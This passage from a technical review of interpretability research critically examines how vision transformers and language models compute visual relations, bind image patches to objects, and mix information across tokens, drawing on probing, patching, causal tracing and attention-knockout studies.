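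Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented alignment search, disputed the interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to the third unit in the small example, which everyone agrees carries the signal. With the supposedly irrelevant part of that direction removed, the patch produces 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer too. This is a fair criticism of the test, but a successful swap alone still can't distinguish a pathway the network uses from a dormant one.

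As a precaution against dormant pathways, Lepori and colleagues applied the search to the residual stream instead of the inside of a sublayer. Makelov and colleagues consider this safer because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through the residual stream, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch. But in a vision transformer, information about an object can also travel through other tokens, including background tokens, so the precaution makes a dormant pathway less likely without ruling it out.

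The results also depend on restricting the search to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm. Such maps reached 100 percent accuracy on a language task even in models with random weights. The paper also repeats an experiment by Geiger and colleagues on a network that compares two pairs, which follows the same logic as the relational task. The first layer had been easier to align than later ones, but the difference disappeared with more powerful maps. The drop at layer 5 in CLIP may therefore partly reflect a change in how the tokens encode colour, not only whether the network still needs that information there.

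### Unfamiliar vectors and a signal for "same"

A network could judge sameness by memorising which of the 256 objects match, or by comparing whatever values the objects have. To test which it does, Lepori and colleagues overwrote the colour or shape coordinates of both objects with new vectors. If the network compares values, two identical vectors should produce the answer "same", and two different ones "different". The swaps worked best when each new vector was the sum of two familiar ones, and less well when it was their average. Vectors whose coordinates were each drawn separately from the range seen in real objects had limited success, and purely random vectors had none. Every version that had any success worked best in layers 2 and 3.

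The comparison therefore extends beyond familiar objects but not to arbitrary values, and Lepori and colleagues call it "somewhat abstract". Some of the gap may be due to format, since each of an object's four tokens received its own vector in the first two conditions, but all four received the same vector in the other two.

The relational task shows the result of the comparison more clearly, because the network has to judge each pair before it can compare the judgments. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell from a pair's tokens whether its objects matched. The probes were nearly perfect from layer 5 onward. They then used the probes' weights as directions in the residual stream. Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 reliably made the network treat it as a mismatch, whatever the objects looked like. Adding the direction for the judgment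 the network had already made about a pair changed little.

In deeper layers the probe still worked, but the intervention soon stopped working. The residual stream presumably keeps the relation after later steps have used it, so using the probe alone would have given too wide a range of layers. Attention within pairs also peaks at layer 5 in this task. Together, these results are the strongest evidence that CLIP has computed the relation by about layer 5 and then uses it. They don't identify which head or feed-forward sublayer performs the comparison.

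### Models without two stages

Lepori and colleagues compared CLIP with five other versions of the base-size transformer. MAE, one of these, learned by filling in hidden patches.

| pretraining | images (millions) | discrimination | relational task | two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3% | 98.3% | yes |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5% | 98.2% | yes |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5% | 89.3% | loosely |
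| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0% | 93.4% | no |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6% | 87.7% | no |
| none | – | 80.5% | 50.1% | no |

DINO and MAE mixed local and global heads throughout the network in both tasks, and the model trained from scratch had almost no local heads in discrimination. Adding a "same" or "different" direction worked in DINOv2 as it did in CLIP, but much less well in DINO, MAE and the ImageNet model. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data produces the two stages, which fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that large models need a lot of data to learn narrow attention. But the models were also trained to do different things, so the comparison can't show whether the amount of data or the training task is responsible.

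MAE is an exception. It didn't show two stages but still did better on the relational task than the ImageNet model, so a model doesn't need to show a clean sequence to be fairly accurate. Either MAE solves the task in another way, or it has two stages that the attention score doesn't detect.

Lepori and colleagues also tried to induce each stage in models trained from scratch on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. One extra training objective encouraged layer 3 to keep shape and colour in separate halves of each token. The other rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7, and, in the relational task, between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

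| added objective | discrimination | relational task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| staged attention | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| both | not reported | 94.1% |

Either repair alone was enough for the discrimination task, but the relational task needed both. With both, accuracy was 91.4 percent (reported in an appendix), but only 77.4 percent on new combinations of shape and colour. Without either repair, the model couldn't fit even its training images for the relational task, so it had failed to find any solution.

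In further tests with shape and colour separated, rewarding attention within pairs was enough to reach 85.6 percent accuracy. Without that reward, accuracy stayed at chance even when the other kinds of attention were rewarded. These experiments test the supposed mechanism by changing it, so they are better evidence that it matters than a comparison of finished models. They show that separate features and attention within pairs help a network learn the task, but MAE's result suggests that the full sequence may not be the only solution.

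### From coloured shapes to ordinary images

Lepori and colleagues tested the discrimination models, without further training, on 1,024 realistic computer-generated images of objects on a table. The objects varied in orientation and distance from the camera, and one could partly cover the other. CLIP was correct on 93.9 percent of the images, and its attention peaked in the same layers as before. DINOv2 also attended first within objects and then between them, but its accuracy was 48.0 percent, no better than chance, so a network can go through both stages and still fail to compare objects correctly. Fine-tuning had taught CLIP to make this particular comparison, so its success doesn't show that it compares objects when matching photographs with captions.

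In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied existing models that process both images and text, without fine-tuning them. They showed each model two sample images with the same made-up name, each containing, for example, three shapes in the order small, large, small. The model then had to choose whether the name applied to an image with the same pattern but new objects or to one with the same objects in a different pattern. In two mid-sized Qwen3.5 models, the early layers represented the samples as more similar to the image with the same objects. The image with the same pattern became the more similar one about 45 percent of the way through the smaller model and 30 percent of the way through the larger one.

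Minegishi and colleagues see this as similar to the two stages in CLIP. However, they scored each layer against two similarity templates that have a correlation of −0.5 across the six pairs of images, so a rise in one score tends to lower the other even if the layer keeps all its information about the objects. A vision encoder also processes each image before these layers and may already have combined the shapes into a pattern.

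Patching individual attention heads in Gemma-4-26B showed that the head that most supported the relational answer was in layer 28 of 30. Removing the three strongest such heads reduced the share of relational answers from 100 to 50 percent when the model answered directly, but the share stayed at 100 percent when the model reasoned in writing first. The two runs in the patching experiment differed in whether the relational match was image A or image B, so a head that only carried the chosen letter to the output would show the same effect as one that represented the relation. This makes the head's depth weak evidence about where the model works out the pattern. Removing the three heads also reduced accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, more than removing random heads did, but these puzzles are coloured grids and are no closer to photographs than the experiment's images.

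*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) found a less orderly progression. Probes recovered counts and coarse relations best from the middle layers. In late layers, they recovered spatial position better but often failed to recover which object was which. A model may therefore have to draw on information from different depths to report both a relation and the objects it relates. Testing this in photographs would require changing one object while keeping the rest of the scene fixed, then measuring the two-by-two contrast in each layer.

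## Telling which patches belong to the same object

Lepori and colleagues knew in advance which tokens belonged to which object, but a network that compares two dogs in a photograph first has to work out which patches show which dog. This is one form of the binding problem, an old question in psychology and neuroscience. It asks how a system that processes features separately keeps track of which ones belong together. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle, so a system can't tell the two pictures apart just by adding up the evidence for each feature. People seldom notice the problem, but patients with Balint's syndrome, a neurological disorder, perceive features but fail to bind them.

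Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* that a network that groups patches correctly may still not represent which colour goes with which shape.

### A probe for pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a probe can predict from two tokens whether their patches show the same object, a relation they call *IsSameObject*. They used photographs with outlined objects from the ADE20K dataset, and DINOv2 divided each photograph into 37 by 37 patches. They trained probes at every layer on pairs drawn from 64 random patches per image.

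An ordinary linear probe can't express this relation. Suppose an image contains two objects, and each token holds a single number, +1 for the first object and −1 for the second:

| x | y | same object? | x + y | x·y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | 1 |
| contrast | | | 0 | 4 |

As with exclusive-or, no threshold on the sum works, but the product gives the right answer every time. Li and colleagues therefore compared several kinds of probe:

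| probe | score for tokens x and y |
|---|---|
| linear | Σ wₖxₖ + Σ wₖyₖ |
| diagonal quadratic | Σ wₖxₖyₖ |
| full quadratic | Σ Wₖₗxₖyₗ, over all pairs of coordinates |
| pointwise | Σ p(c)q(c) |

The diagonal probe multiplies only matching coordinates, which fails if the network mixes several features in each coordinate. Suppose a token stores an object's identity p and an irrelevant feature q as the two coordinates p + q and p − q. For two tokens, the products of matching coordinates add up to 2pp′ + 2qq′, so the irrelevant feature counts as much as the identity. The full probe can also add the products of different coordinates, which sum to 2pp′ − 2qq′, so the irrelevant feature cancels, leaving 4pp′.

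The pointwise probe turns each of the two patches' tokens into probabilities over object classes or individual objects, then compares the two distributions, p(c) and q(c). If both patches clearly show a car, the class version gives a score of 1 even when the cars are different.

In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. Li and colleagues conclude that the information about which patches belong together is spread over many coordinates and is more specific than object class. The quadratic probe's advantage over the pointwise probe on individual objects is harder to interpret, because the pointwise probe had to learn to sort patches into ten slots, which is a different and probably harder training problem.

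### Accuracy and depth

Most pairs of patches show different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6 percent of the time. Depth in this table runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

| model | best accuracy | depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
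| ViT-L, trained on labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 0.13 |

A single threshold on the distance between two patches gives 77.16 percent, more than the MAE probe. The appendix describes this as a distance between embeddings, but also as capturing statistics of the dataset, which suggests distance in the image. Over this baseline, DINOv2-Large gains 13 points instead of 17.6, and CLIP gains about 6 instead of 10.

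The best layers of the four large transformers range in depth from 0.13 to 0.78, whereas they should be at similar depths if the architecture set a single depth for integration. However, these peaks are also weak evidence that the models integrate at different depths. The curves for CLIP and the label-trained model are nearly flat, so a small change in accuracy could move their peaks a long way, and MAE's accuracy is low at every layer. Only DINOv2 shows a clear rise, which begins in the middle layers, and even its peak may come well after the layer where the network first relates the patches.

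CLIP was also at a disadvantage. It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so Li and colleagues cut each larger image into crops and ran the model on each one separately. The network cannot combine information from patches in different crops, so any success on such pairs must come from what the two tokens happen to have in common. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs within a crop and across crops would show how much of the score requires integration.

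Other researchers have found relevant steps in much earlier layers. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) looked for attention heads that follow an outline from one patch to the next. They measured the attention that a patch on the edge of a blob receives from its neighbours before and after rotating the patch, which keeps its pixels but breaks the outline. Some heads, mostly in the first four of 12 layers, gave the patch much more attention when the outline was unbroken. Their attention depends on how the contents of two patches fit together, so this is joint computation, at least over very short distances. Removing the five strongest heads often reduced the accuracy of an *IsSameObject* probe more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, though Tartaglini and Lepori call this result somewhat preliminary.

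*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) grouped the attention heads of DINO by which patches they treat as similar. Heads that separated objects from the background were common in layers 8 to 10 as well as in the last layer, where they made up 8 of the 12 heads. Linking neighbouring edges and separating whole objects may therefore happen at quite different depths.

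### Does the training method matter?

Other results for MAE cast doubt on Li and colleagues' view that its low accuracy is a sign that transformers acquire binding only through certain kinds of training. On images with two identical blobs, Tartaglini and Lepori's probes reached 99.0 percent for MAE and 98.7 percent for DINOv2. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, tested pairs of patches from the same class of object. They report the AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.836 for an MAE trained on COCO, another collection of annotated photographs, and 0.833 for DINOv2. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, found that plain similarity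 between patch features in the last layer followed object boundaries better in MAE than in the original DINO, but less well than in DINOv2.

All three used the base-size MAE, whereas Li and colleagues used the large one. The images and their preparation also differed, so it's unclear what caused the low score. The low score doesn't show that learning to fill in hidden patches prevents a network from grouping patches by object.

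### Subspace, attention and ablation

Li and colleagues assume that each token is the sum of two parts, one representing the patch's features and the other representing the object the patch belongs to. To isolate the object part, they used four copies of one car, each aligned the same way with the patch grid, and subtracted the tokens of one copy from the corresponding tokens of the other three. Because corresponding patches look the same, this should remove most of the feature part. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each remaining copy, along only three directions. They conclude that *IsSameObject* lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

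Position could produce the same clusters. If each token stores its column number and the second car is 10 columns to the right of the first, corresponding tokens differ by 10, but so do two patches of empty background with the same spacing. Li and colleagues prove that without position vectors, attention would give identical patches identical outputs, so position must play some role when the objects are identical. Repeating the subtraction on background patches would show whether the clusters reflect the object or only its position.

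They also compared the probe's scores in one layer with the attention weights in the next, using an image of two identical cars and a boat. The correlations in two middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201, so the scores account for at most about 4 percent of the variance in the attention weights. Nearby patches may attend to each other more and belong to the same object more often, which could explain correlations of this size.

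For the ablation, Li and colleagues used the probe's matrix to extract a component from each token at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, the best layer. They shuffled these components between patches, then retrained linear classifiers to label patches by class or by individual object. The scores measure how much the predicted and true regions overlap.

| shuffled | overlap, classes | overlap, individual objects | DINO training loss |
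|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| half | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| everything | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |

When they instead gave every patch the average component of its true object, the overlap for individual objects rose to 37.02 percent, while the overlap for classes fell slightly to 43.59 percent. The improvement is weak evidence, because the researchers used the correct outlines to compute the averages and so supplied part of the answer. The shuffling experiment shows that the network and the classifiers depend on something in this component, but it might be class or position, since the probe can use both. Shuffling an equally large component along other directions would be a useful control. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

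### Binding weakens with distance

An overall accuracy can hide where a probe fails, since two random patches of one object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a single-author preprint, therefore measured how the probability that the probe links two patches of the same object changes with the distance d between them, in patches. With object size held within a fixed range, the probability roughly follows

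P(d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c.

Here λ is the distance over which the first term falls to 37 percent of its value, and c is a floor that doesn't depend on distance. For DINOv3-Large on COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. Singal doesn't report a, but the probability for the nearest pairs was 0.69. If these pairs are 2 patches apart on average, a·exp(−2/5.5) is 0.69 − 0.43 = 0.26, and a is about 0.37. At a distance of 10 patches, this gives

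P(10) = 0.37·exp(−10/5.5) + 0.43 ≈ 0.06 + 0.43 = 0.49.

Beyond 15 patches, the measured probability was 0.44, almost at the floor.

On ADE20K, the share of same-object pairs that the probe classified correctly fell from 97.5 percent for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6 percent for those of 64 or more. Distance explains most of this drop, because at equal distances the probe treats small and large objects much alike:

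| object size (patches) | d = 0–3 | 3–6 | 6–10 | 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 64 or more | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The probe was also worse at detecting that two patches came from different objects when the objects shared a class, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. Matching the pairs for distance or object size hardly changed the gap. After controlling for size, Singal found almost no difference in binding between partly hidden and fully visible objects, although the partly hidden ones had seemed easier to bind before.

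The two models differed in where these effects appeared. This table gives the same-class gap in percentage points, with object size matched:

| depth | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| DINOv3 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

The exponential also fitted well early in DINOv3 but only in the final third of DINOv2. Singal calls the comparison preliminary. He probed only four of the 24 layers in each model, so the true peaks could lie in layers between those four. The models differ in several ways, including how they encode position, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

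For DINOv2, the trend conflicts with an observation by Li and colleagues. In their test images with red cars, the probe separated identical cars in the middle layers but increasingly grouped them towards the last layer, whereas Singal found the least confusion between objects of the same class in the last layer. Singal's result comes from many photographs and Li and colleagues' from a few constructed images, but neither is enough to settle how binding changes with depth.

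### Weak integration or a limit of the probe

The decay could mean that the network only links patches over short distances, or that the probe can't recover the longer links. Singal repeated the measurement with three kinds of probe. In DINOv3, the probability fell by 0.19 from near to far pairs with a full quadratic probe, by 0.33 with a diagonal one, and by 0.44 with a small neural network. The decay appears with all three probes, so it isn't an artefact of any single one, but its size depends heavily on which one is used.

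All three probes also take only two tokens at a time. A network could represent a long object as a chain of links between neighbouring patches, and a probe that receives only the two ends would miss it. The local procedure for testing connectedness uses such a chain, and people may do something similar. Adeli and colleagues asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph were on the same object. Students took longer to answer when the dots were further apart, but only if both dots were on the same object. They were right 90 percent of the time, so slower answers at greater distances do not imply a failure to bind. One could test the network by counting two patches as linked whenever a chain of high-scoring neighbours joins them.

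The opposite error is also possible, because a pairwise probe can succeed when the network has combined nothing. Suppose each token stores only its own patch's position, as an angle θ that grows by 6 degrees per column, and its class k, which is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The token is (cos θ, sin θ, k), and a quadratic probe can compute

cos θ·cos θ′ + sin θ·sin θ′ + kk′ = cos(θ − θ′) + kk′.

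For two dog patches, this score falls from 1.87 at a distance of 5 columns to 1 at a distance of 15. For a dog patch and a cat patch, it falls from −0.13 to −1. The score therefore declines with distance, works less well on large objects and can't reliably separate two dogs standing side by side. These are the main effects that Singal reports. Yet each token depends on only one patch, so information from the two patches is combined only in the probe. Real tokens also contain information from other patches, since recognising a patch of plain fur as part of a dog probably takes some context, but this wouldn't require a record of which dog the patch belongs to.

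Singal considers the decay close to expected, because nearby patches have similar features, and puts more weight on the floor. Proximity can't explain the floor, since it doesn't depend on distance, and its size roughly follows the same-class gap across the layers. This suggests that part of the probe's score reflects what the patches show instead of where they are. However, a floor of 0.43 is not high in itself, because Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, and a probe with no information would give every pair about 0.5. It is more useful to compare the floor with the probe's score for equally distant patches on different objects.

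Singal also argues that the probe detects more than similar features, because its same-class gap is about twice that of a classifier based on cosine similarity (4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3). But cosine similarity weights every direction in the token equally, while a trained probe can emphasise those that indicate class. One would expect a larger gap from a probe that measures similarity of class more effectively.

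Experiments with stricter controls suggest that proximity explains much of the probes' success, but not all of it. When Tartaglini and Lepori tested their blob probes on scrambled patches, accuracy was still between 81 and 87 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for always giving the more common answer. Most of the probes' success therefore didn't depend on an intact outline.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removes both class and distance as cues. For example, it compares pairs of patches on one zebra with pairs on two zebras in the same photograph, with equal numbers of each at every distance and direction. Before this matching, distance alone predicted whether two patches belonged to the same object with an AUC of 0.79 on COCO; afterwards it was at chance. On matched pairs, the similarity between whole tokens reached only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models. Queries and keys, the vectors that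 an attention head compares to set its weights, scored higher, at 0.62 to 0.81 for the best comparison in each model. The experiment trained no probe and selected the heads on separate images.

The strongest result comes from *Objects as Addresses*, which defines a patch's address as the average position it attends to. In one DINOv2 attention head, two different body parts had more similar addresses when they belonged to the same person than when they belonged to different people, with an AUC of 0.935. The pairs were again matched for distance and direction, and a person's head looks nothing like their torso, so position and local appearance alone are unlikely to explain this result. The tokens must contain some information about the person beyond their own patch. This attention head is in layer 10 of 12, where identical copies of a zebra also had separate addresses. So the network can still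 distinguish identical objects in a late layer, even though the probe that Li and colleagues used on a larger DINOv2 grouped them together.

None of these experiments measures a two-by-two contrast inside the network. One could record the token of a patch in the middle of a horse while replacing the head, the hindquarters, both or neither. A nonzero contrast in that token would show joint computation by the network, because the measurement would not involve a probe that could do the multiplying itself.

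### Binding colour to shape

Huang and colleagues tested whether DINOv2-Large represents which features belong together. Every image contains 18 objects, each a different combination of one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. They trained probes to determine which of the 64 possible objects were present, then estimated the share of this information that each probe recovered from the last layer.

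| probe | tokens | information recovered | beyond the list of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | class token | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| quadratic | class token | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| neural network | class token | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| attention, then quadratic | patch tokens | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The last column excludes anything that can be inferred from which colours and shapes appear somewhere in the image. By that measure, the linear probe recovered almost nothing, while the quadratic probe did nearly as well as the neural network. The class token apparently represents the objects largely through products of colour and shape.

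Some of this information could come from counting. If an image has six shapes and six red objects, every shape must occur in red, and a class token can collect such counts by addition. The token probably doesn't store the counts as separate numbers, because the linear probe did poorly, but comparing images with identical counts would test this properly. The high score for patch tokens requires even less integration, because the patches that show an object already contain its colour and at least part of its shape. The class token has to combine this information from all over the image, and more than half of it is missing from the token.

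## Combining words across positions in language models

Words raise the same problem as patches, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Neither "space" nor "needle" has much to do with Seattle, but the Space Needle is a tower there. A language model that completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" therefore has to combine the two words into a name before it can retrieve the tower's location.

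As in vision transformers, the architecture hardly limits which tokens' information can be combined. In BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words, every token can attend to every other, and in GPT models, which predict the next token, each token can attend to all the earlier ones. Researchers have measured how much each layer actually mixes information across tokens, and their results differ widely.

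### How much of a token comes from its neighbours

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured mixing in BERT with gradients, much as Luo and colleagues measured the effective receptive field. If xᵢ is the input vector at position i and eⱼ is the token at position j in some layer, the share of input i in that token is

c(i, j) = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖.

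A token's own input contributed a median of 30.6 percent to its representation after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth and last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so even the last figure is about six times what each token would contribute if all contributed equally. A token's own input was always the largest single contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two, another input contributed more in 30 percent of cases. Among the other inputs, close neighbours contributed most at every layer, although the share from distant words grew with depth.

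The tokens remained recognisable despite strong mixing. After applying a suitable linear transformation, Brunner and colleagues could match 93 percent of the tokens in the last layer to the right word in the same text.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, took a different approach. For a given text, one can write the output of an attention sublayer, including the residual stream and the normalisation that follows, as a sum of one vector from each input token plus a constant. Their mixing ratio for a token is

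r = ‖sum of the vectors from other tokens‖ / (‖sum of the vectors from other tokens‖ + ‖vector from the token itself‖).

Suppose a head puts 10 percent of its weight on the token itself and 90 percent on others. Judged by the weights, mixing is 90 percent. But if the vectors from the other tokens add up to a length of 2, and the token's own vector has a length of 10 because the residual stream carries most of it, the ratio is 2/12, or about 17 percent. The averages for BERT and the similar model RoBERTa show how much the choice of measure matters:

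| what the measure includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| weights and the vectors they multiply | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| weights, with the residual stream assumed to count equally | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| weights, vectors and the actual residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| all of these and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

When only attention is analysed, each layer appears to replace a token almost entirely with its context. But when the residual stream and normalisation are included, more than four fifths of the output comes from the token itself on average. The context's share varies widely, from 1.3 to 61.3 percent in BERT.

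If every layer of BERT kept 81.2 percent of a token, about 8 percent would be left after 12 layers (0.812¹² ≈ 0.08), which is close to the 10.7 percent that Brunner and colleagues found. After the first layer, however, the two measures differ widely, at about 81 percent for Kobayashi and colleagues and 31 percent for Brunner and colleagues. Part of the gap may arise because Brunner and colleagues add the lengths of the separate gradients, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors first and then take the length. For example, the lengths of fifty vectors of length 0.2 add up to 10, but if the vectors point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of only about 1.4.

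Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, object that the ratio treats everything in the residual stream as the token's own, although by the middle layers the stream already contains a lot of context. They are right that a ratio of 19 percent doesn't mean that a token is 81 percent its original word, because the ratio only describes how much new mixing happens in one layer.

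### Distances and removed values

A long vector can also push the output in the wrong direction. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measure how close each token's vector Tⱼ is to the output y. Their method, ALTI, gives token j the score

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁)

and divides by the total so that the scores add up to one. The subscript 1 means that lengths are sums of absolute coordinates, which prevents a few very large coordinates from dominating as they would if squared. Take three vectors that add up to y = (3, 2):

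| token | vector | share by Euclidean length | ALTI score | share by ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | 55% | 5 − 2 = 3 | 60% |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | 27% | 5 − 7 < 0, so 0 | 0% |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 19% | 5 − 3 = 2 | 40% |

ALTI gives the second token a score of zero because its vector points away from the output. But the output still depends on that token, since it would be (5, 2) without it. ALTI therefore measures which tokens support the result, and can miss a token that suppresses something.

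To cover several layers, ALTI multiplies the matrices of shares from each layer. If token A takes half its content from B, and B took half its content from C one layer earlier, A gets a quarter of its content from C by that route. Removing ALTI's highest-ranked words from restaurant and business reviews gave a score of 0.255 for BERT's loss of confidence, compared with 0.111 for the best gradient method. But ALTI leaves out the feed-forward sublayers, which could amplify or discard the information that attention moves between tokens.

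Mohebbi and colleagues propose a method, value zeroing, that includes them. To measure how much token i uses token j in a layer, they set j's value vectors to zero in every head, leave the attention weights unchanged and run the rest of the layer. The score is the cosine distance between token i's normal and altered outputs.

Value zeroing was tested on sentences where one word determines the grammar. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the missing word is "do" rather than "does" because "pictures" is plural. Raw attention gave the decisive word less weight than random scores did, while value zeroing gave it more than the other context-mixing methods did. Value zeroing's scores also tended to be higher in layers where a probe could more easily read from the masked token whether the verb should be singular or plural. The correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.12 for the vectors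 that Kobayashi and colleagues use, but it is based on only 12 layers. When combined across layers, value zeroing's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the effect of removing each word from the input. This was the highest of the methods tested, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained.

Mohebbi and colleagues also found that gradient scores fell with depth while the probes improved, and concluded that gradients are unsuitable for comparing layers. However, they took the gradient of the final answer with respect to each layer's tokens, while Brunner and colleagues took the gradient of each layer's tokens with respect to the input. The result therefore doesn't directly count against the measure Brunner and colleagues used.

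Leaving the attention weights unchanged also means that value zeroing can't detect, within a layer, when one token affects another by drawing attention away from a third. The head described earlier combines two patches in this way, with one controlling how much of the other gets through. None of the four measures distinguishes joint computation from addition, so a high score anywhere in the network is evidence only of mixing.

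### Restoring a fact in a damaged prompt

Measures of mixing also don't show which parts of the combined information the model needs for its answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues investigated this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) with causal tracing, the form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. For the Space Needle prompt, the experimenter adds noise to the name's input vectors, then restores one token in one layer to its value from the normal run. The indirect effect of that token and layer is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle". Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" for this prompt from 0.923 to 0.001 in GPT-J, an older language model with 28 layers.

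Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent, and noise lowered it by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the last token of the name in layer 15, counting from 0, raised it by 8.7 points, almost half of what the noise had removed. In the Space Needle prompt this token is "le", because the model splits "Needle" in two. Restoring the last token of the prompt in a late layer also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from that token's final state.

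They then restored the output of each kind of sublayer separately. At the last token of the name, restoring feed-forward sublayers had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They therefore proposed that feed-forward sublayers in the middle layers recognise the name and add facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

One experiment tested the role of the feed-forward sublayers by restoring a value at the last token of the name while freezing the later feed-forward sublayers at that position in their corrupted state. Values restored in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention sublayers made no such difference.

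This is good evidence that the feed-forward sublayers matter, but weak evidence that attention doesn't. Only attention can bring "Space" to the position of "le", so the model can't recognise the name without attention. In the restored run, "Space" is still noisy, so attention would carry noisy information to "le" whether or not the experimenter froze it. Restoring attention's output alone is also unlikely to be enough, because the vector for "le" is noisy too. As with the imaginary "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoration makes the step where the information has already been gathered look more important than the steps that carried it there.

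The layer number is approximate because, as Hase and colleagues note, researchers usually restore a block of neighbouring layers at once, ten in the Space Needle example. The clear peak also depends on the use of noise. Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker peak when they swapped in a similar name instead.

Adding noise to the entire name can't show which of its words the model combines. An experimenter could replace only "Space", only "Needle", both or neither, and calculate the two-by-two contrast at "le" in each layer. The contrast would be close to zero if "le" collected the two words without combining them, but it should differ from zero once the model had recognised the tower.

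### Blocking the route to the answer

Causal tracing finds where information is present but not when it moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested when it moves using attention knockout. They set the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax that turns scores into weights. This makes the weight zero, so no information can pass directly from the second position to the first in that layer.

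"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Each prompt contained a name and other words expressing a relation. The study blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt, across nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, and blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 percent. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the name did, even when the name came later in the prompt.

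Geva and colleagues also examined what the last token of the name contains before the answer moves to another position. They multiplied the token's vector by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word, then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring words were related to the subject, according to Wikipedia. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. Averaging the input vectors for the pieces of the name gave only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL, so most of the associations weren't in the input vectors.

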